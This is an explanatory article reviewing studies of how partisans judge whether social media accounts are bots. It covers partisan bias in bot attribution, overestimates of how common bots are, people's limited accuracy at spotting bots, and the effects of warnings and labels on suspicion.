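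The story that Ukrainian drone strikes had silenced Russian bots suggests why suspecting bots is appealing. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (Texty.org.ua, 2026) quotes DiResta as saying that the story supports a comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real. In *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026), experts similarly said that people had started to "see what they wanted to see" in the data.

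### The same tweets, judged by each party

*Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) tested whether partisans are more likely to suspect that a bot wrote a message when they disagree with it. In the first study, 491 Americans read four liberal and four conservative replies to tweets and rated each from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). In the second, 498 people rated 16 real tweets, half of them from the Internet Research Agency.

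| Tweets | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, first study | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Conservative, first study | 4.39 | 3.82 |
| Liberal, second study | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Conservative, second study | 4.17 | 3.85 |

In both studies, the party that disagreed with the tweets found them more bot-like than the party that agreed did. The difference was almost half a standard deviation in the first study and 0.38 standard deviations in the second. With a difference of 0.38, about 65% of the party that disagreed would be more suspicious than the average member of the other party.

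The two parties cannot both be right about the same tweets, but the comparison does not show which is wrong. Schweitzer and colleagues note that operators have mostly used political bots to promote conservative causes, so Democrats' suspicion of conservative tweets may be partly accurate. Unfamiliarity may also contribute to the difference, along with hostility. A Democrat who has never heard a friend praise Donald Trump might find a tweet praising him unnatural.

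Participants gave the agency's tweets an average of 4.26 and ordinary users' tweets 3.29, a difference about three times as large as the one between the parties. The partisan bias was about the same for both kinds of tweet. But the agency employed people to write posts, so participants may have recognised propaganda rather than automation.

Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were bots. Disagreeing with an account made people more likely to suspect it, but only among those more familiar with Twitter. According to a University of Duisburg-Essen statement (2021), participants who used detection software mostly did so to confirm an opinion they had already formed. In the same statement, Wischnewski argues that few users are likely to fall for bots in direct contact, because a bot would have to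 both seem human and share their opinions.

This kind of suspicion can protect people from the other side's bots while leaving them open to bots that agree with them. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), Yan and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots.

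Partisans also disagree about whom bots are meant to influence. Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, surveyed 452 Twitter users and found that they tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents instead of seeing a shared threat. The appendix reports that when asked how far bots are created to influence Democrats' views, Republicans averaged 3.88 and Democrats 3.19, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

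### What people do with a post they think is a bot's

In another experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, 500 people read a tweet that praised a politician from the other party. The researchers told a random half that a person had posted it and the other half that a bot had. Those who thought it came from a bot took it less seriously, rating it 2.12 on average compared with 3.50 in the other group. They also trusted it less, with an average of 1.72 compared with 3.02. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

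These effects are large, about 0.9 standard deviations, but the label may not have caused all of them. The bot group also saw an image of several accounts posting the same tweet, which could make a message look less trustworthy whoever wrote it. This group was also told that the tweet came from a bot, which may be more convincing than their own suspicion.

Suspicion of bots does harm when people mistake someone's sincere opinion for machine output, though paying less attention to a real bot may be sensible. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, described going through accounts that people suspected of being bots and finding that none were automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign. In Twitter's *How do you tell if someone on Twitter is a person or a robot?*, he warned that calling opponents bots dehumanises them. Twitter had an interest in playing down the number of bots, and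 Roth's anecdote doesn't show how often users are wrong.

There is less evidence that suspicion makes people dislike the other party. In a study of 498 people, Schweitzer and colleagues found that those who attributed more of the other side's election tweets to bots also felt colder towards that side, relative to their own. The correlation was only −0.12, so suspicion accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in warmth. Dislike could also cause the suspicion, since people who already dislike a party may be more likely to call its supporters bots.

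Suspicion could even reduce hostility in some cases. Suppose a Republican receives 20 insulting replies from accounts that appear to be Democrats. If he thinks they are real, he may conclude that Democrats are hateful, but if he thinks a foreign operator runs them, he may blame the operator. Schweitzer and colleagues considered this possibility, but the correlation they found suggests it is not the usual pattern. They did not test whether telling people that opponents' posts came from bots changed those people's feelings about the other party.

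### How many bots people think there are

*Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied beliefs about bots in general. The article on Texty.org.ua drew on this Indiana University research in October 2026, after the Yandex strikes. The team asked 964 people what percentage of social media accounts were bots, then had them label 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as bots or people. Participants got no feedback, and afterwards the team repeated the questions.

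| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on oneself (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on other users (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Want "a lot more strict" rules on bots (656 people) | 27.1% | 38.6% |

The first estimate was already well above Twitter's figure of 5% for false or spam accounts, an academic estimate of 9–15%, and even Elon Musk's claim of 20%. Nobody knows the true share, and those figures are for Twitter, while the question covered all social media. Still, participants very probably guessed too high, as 31.9% would mean that nearly one account in three was a bot.

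Participants probably raised their average estimate to 37.8% because they treated the 20 profiles as typical. Half of those profiles were bots, and the estimate moved about a third of the way from 31.9% to 50%. Outside an experiment, someone who reads five news stories about bot networks may make the same mistake and conclude that bots are everywhere, although journalists chose the accounts in those stories because they were fake.

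The volunteers also thought that bots influenced others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person perception. Most people cannot be harder to influence than most others, but the volunteers were unusually active online, so some may have been right that the average user was more vulnerable. The gap between how much they thought bots influenced others and how much they thought bots influenced them widened only slightly after the task.

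Support for stricter rules grew most among people who became less confident that they could recognise bots or came to think that bots influenced others more. An increase in people's estimates of how many bots exist did not predict this growth in support. Together, these changes in belief explained only about 3% of the variation, so they explain little about why any particular person wanted stricter rules.

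The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the profiles. Some of the changes may have come from participants thinking about bots for several minutes or guessing what the researchers expected. The team asked the second set of questions right after participants saw the profiles, so the effects may have faded within days.

### How well people recognise bots

Yan and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical Democrat labelled about 78% of the profiles correctly when all of them were clear cases, and about 70% when half were ambiguous. Republicans did about two percentage points worse. Guessing would give 50%. These figures may be too high, because the team settled the ambiguous cases partly by a majority vote of participants, which makes the majority right by definition.

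People's confidence before the task explained less than 1% of the differences in their accuracy, and those who became more confident during the task tended to be slightly less accurate.

Like detection software, people with this accuracy would make mostly false accusations on a platform where bots are rare. If 10% of accounts were bots and a user correctly identified 75% of the bots and 75% of the people, three out of four of the user's accusations would be wrong.

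Accounts run by large language models are probably harder to recognise. IET's *Spot the bot* describes a University of Notre Dame experiment in which such accounts joined political discussions with people on the social network Mastodon, and the people found it difficult to tell which accounts were bots. Lrytas' *Žmonės nepastebi 60 proc. DI botų socialiniuose tinkluose* (September 2026) reports on a test by Surfshark, a company that sells security software. Surfshark showed 1,722 people simulated social media feeds, and they recognised 40% of the comments written by AI bots.

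The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how many human comments the participants also called bots. If they flagged 40% of those too, they did no better than guessing. The differences between types of bot are more informative. Participants recognised 50.2% of the negative bots and were most likely to miss friendly bots that made logical points. If people treat hostility as a sign of automation, they will miss polite bots and may wrongly accuse angry people of being bots.

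### Warnings and labels

A warning about bots can make people more willing to call an account a bot without making them better at telling bots from people. Suppose someone looks at 100 accounts, 10 of them bots, and suspects 5 of the bots and 9 of the people. After a warning, she becomes more suspicious of every account and suspects 7 of the bots and 20 of the people. She has caught two more bots but wrongly suspected 11 more people, and the share of her suspicions that are correct has fallen from 36% to 26%.

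Yan and colleagues' results fit this concern, because seeing bots raised people's estimates of how common bots were and lowered their confidence. But each person did the recognition task only once, so the study can't show whether the experience improved or worsened later judgements. The team warns that alerting people to bots could unintentionally deepen a culture of distrust.

A label on a particular account or post is more specific than a general warning and, if correct, should cause fewer false accusations. But *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which labelling content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic and made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. If a platform labels only some of its bots, users may therefore trust the unlabelled ones more than they would have without any labels.

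### When suspicion is reasonable

Bots exist and some of them are political, so not every accusation is prejudice. Elmas used Botometer's records to study which accounts people suspect. After he removed bulk users and apparent scripts, the records contained about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. A check does not show why someone made it, but it usually suggests at least some doubt about the account.

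The detector gave little support to most individual suspicions. The median bot score was 0.35, with 16.5% of the accounts scoring 0.8 or more and 31.5% scoring 0.2 or less. The 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day had a median score of 0.63. By August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of these, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

Suspicion by several people is therefore better evidence than one person's hunch, but it is still far from proof. Botometer and its users may both mistake very active partisans for bots, and platforms suspend accounts for many reasons besides automation. Users who suspected the accounts may also have caused some of the suspensions by reporting them.

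A crowd's suspicions are also weaker evidence that an account is a bot if its members all got the idea from the same person. In October 2022, Elon Musk polled Twitter users on a peace settlement between Ukraine and Russia, and blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against him. Later that month, bot checks suddenly concentrated on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian presidential adviser who had publicly opposed Musk's plan. Elmas connects the checks to this dispute, though the timing alone does not prove that Musk's accusation caused them.

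Botometer also let users say whether they thought an account was a bot and why. Of the explanations for answering "bot", 15.3% mentioned how much the account posted, 12.0% mentioned repeated content and 11.1% mentioned coordination with other accounts. Political content, which is weak evidence of whether software runs an account, was mentioned in 12.9%. Elmas also cites Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that Twitter users increasingly called others bots to discredit them in political discussions.

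The arithmetic behind bot scores also applies to the cues people use to judge whether an account is a bot. Suppose that 10% of accounts are bots, that people are evenly divided between two parties, and that two-thirds of the bots support the party a user opposes. A bot is then only a third more likely than a person to support that party, so seeing an account support it should raise the user's estimate that the account is a bot from 10% to about 13%. If she also sees the account repeatedly post the same sentences as dozens of others within seconds, and this is 20 times as common among bots, her estimate should rise to about 75%.

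By this reasoning, if most political bots are conservative, a Democrat can reasonably be a little more suspicious of conservative accounts. But she is showing partisan bias if she calls an account a bot mainly because she disagrees with it, or if she would excuse the same posting habits in a liberal account.

Even during a heavy campaign of fake activity, disagreement may be a poor sign that an account is fake. WSB-TV reported that the suspected accounts in the race for governor of Georgia targeted both candidates. If those accounts wrote one in four replies, as estimated, someone who dismissed every reply as fake would have been wrong about three in four.

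Readers who correctly identify a bot and dismiss what it shares may still be dismissing an opinion that a real person wrote and believes. In the Brexit debate, for example, bots mostly retweeted accounts that were not bots.
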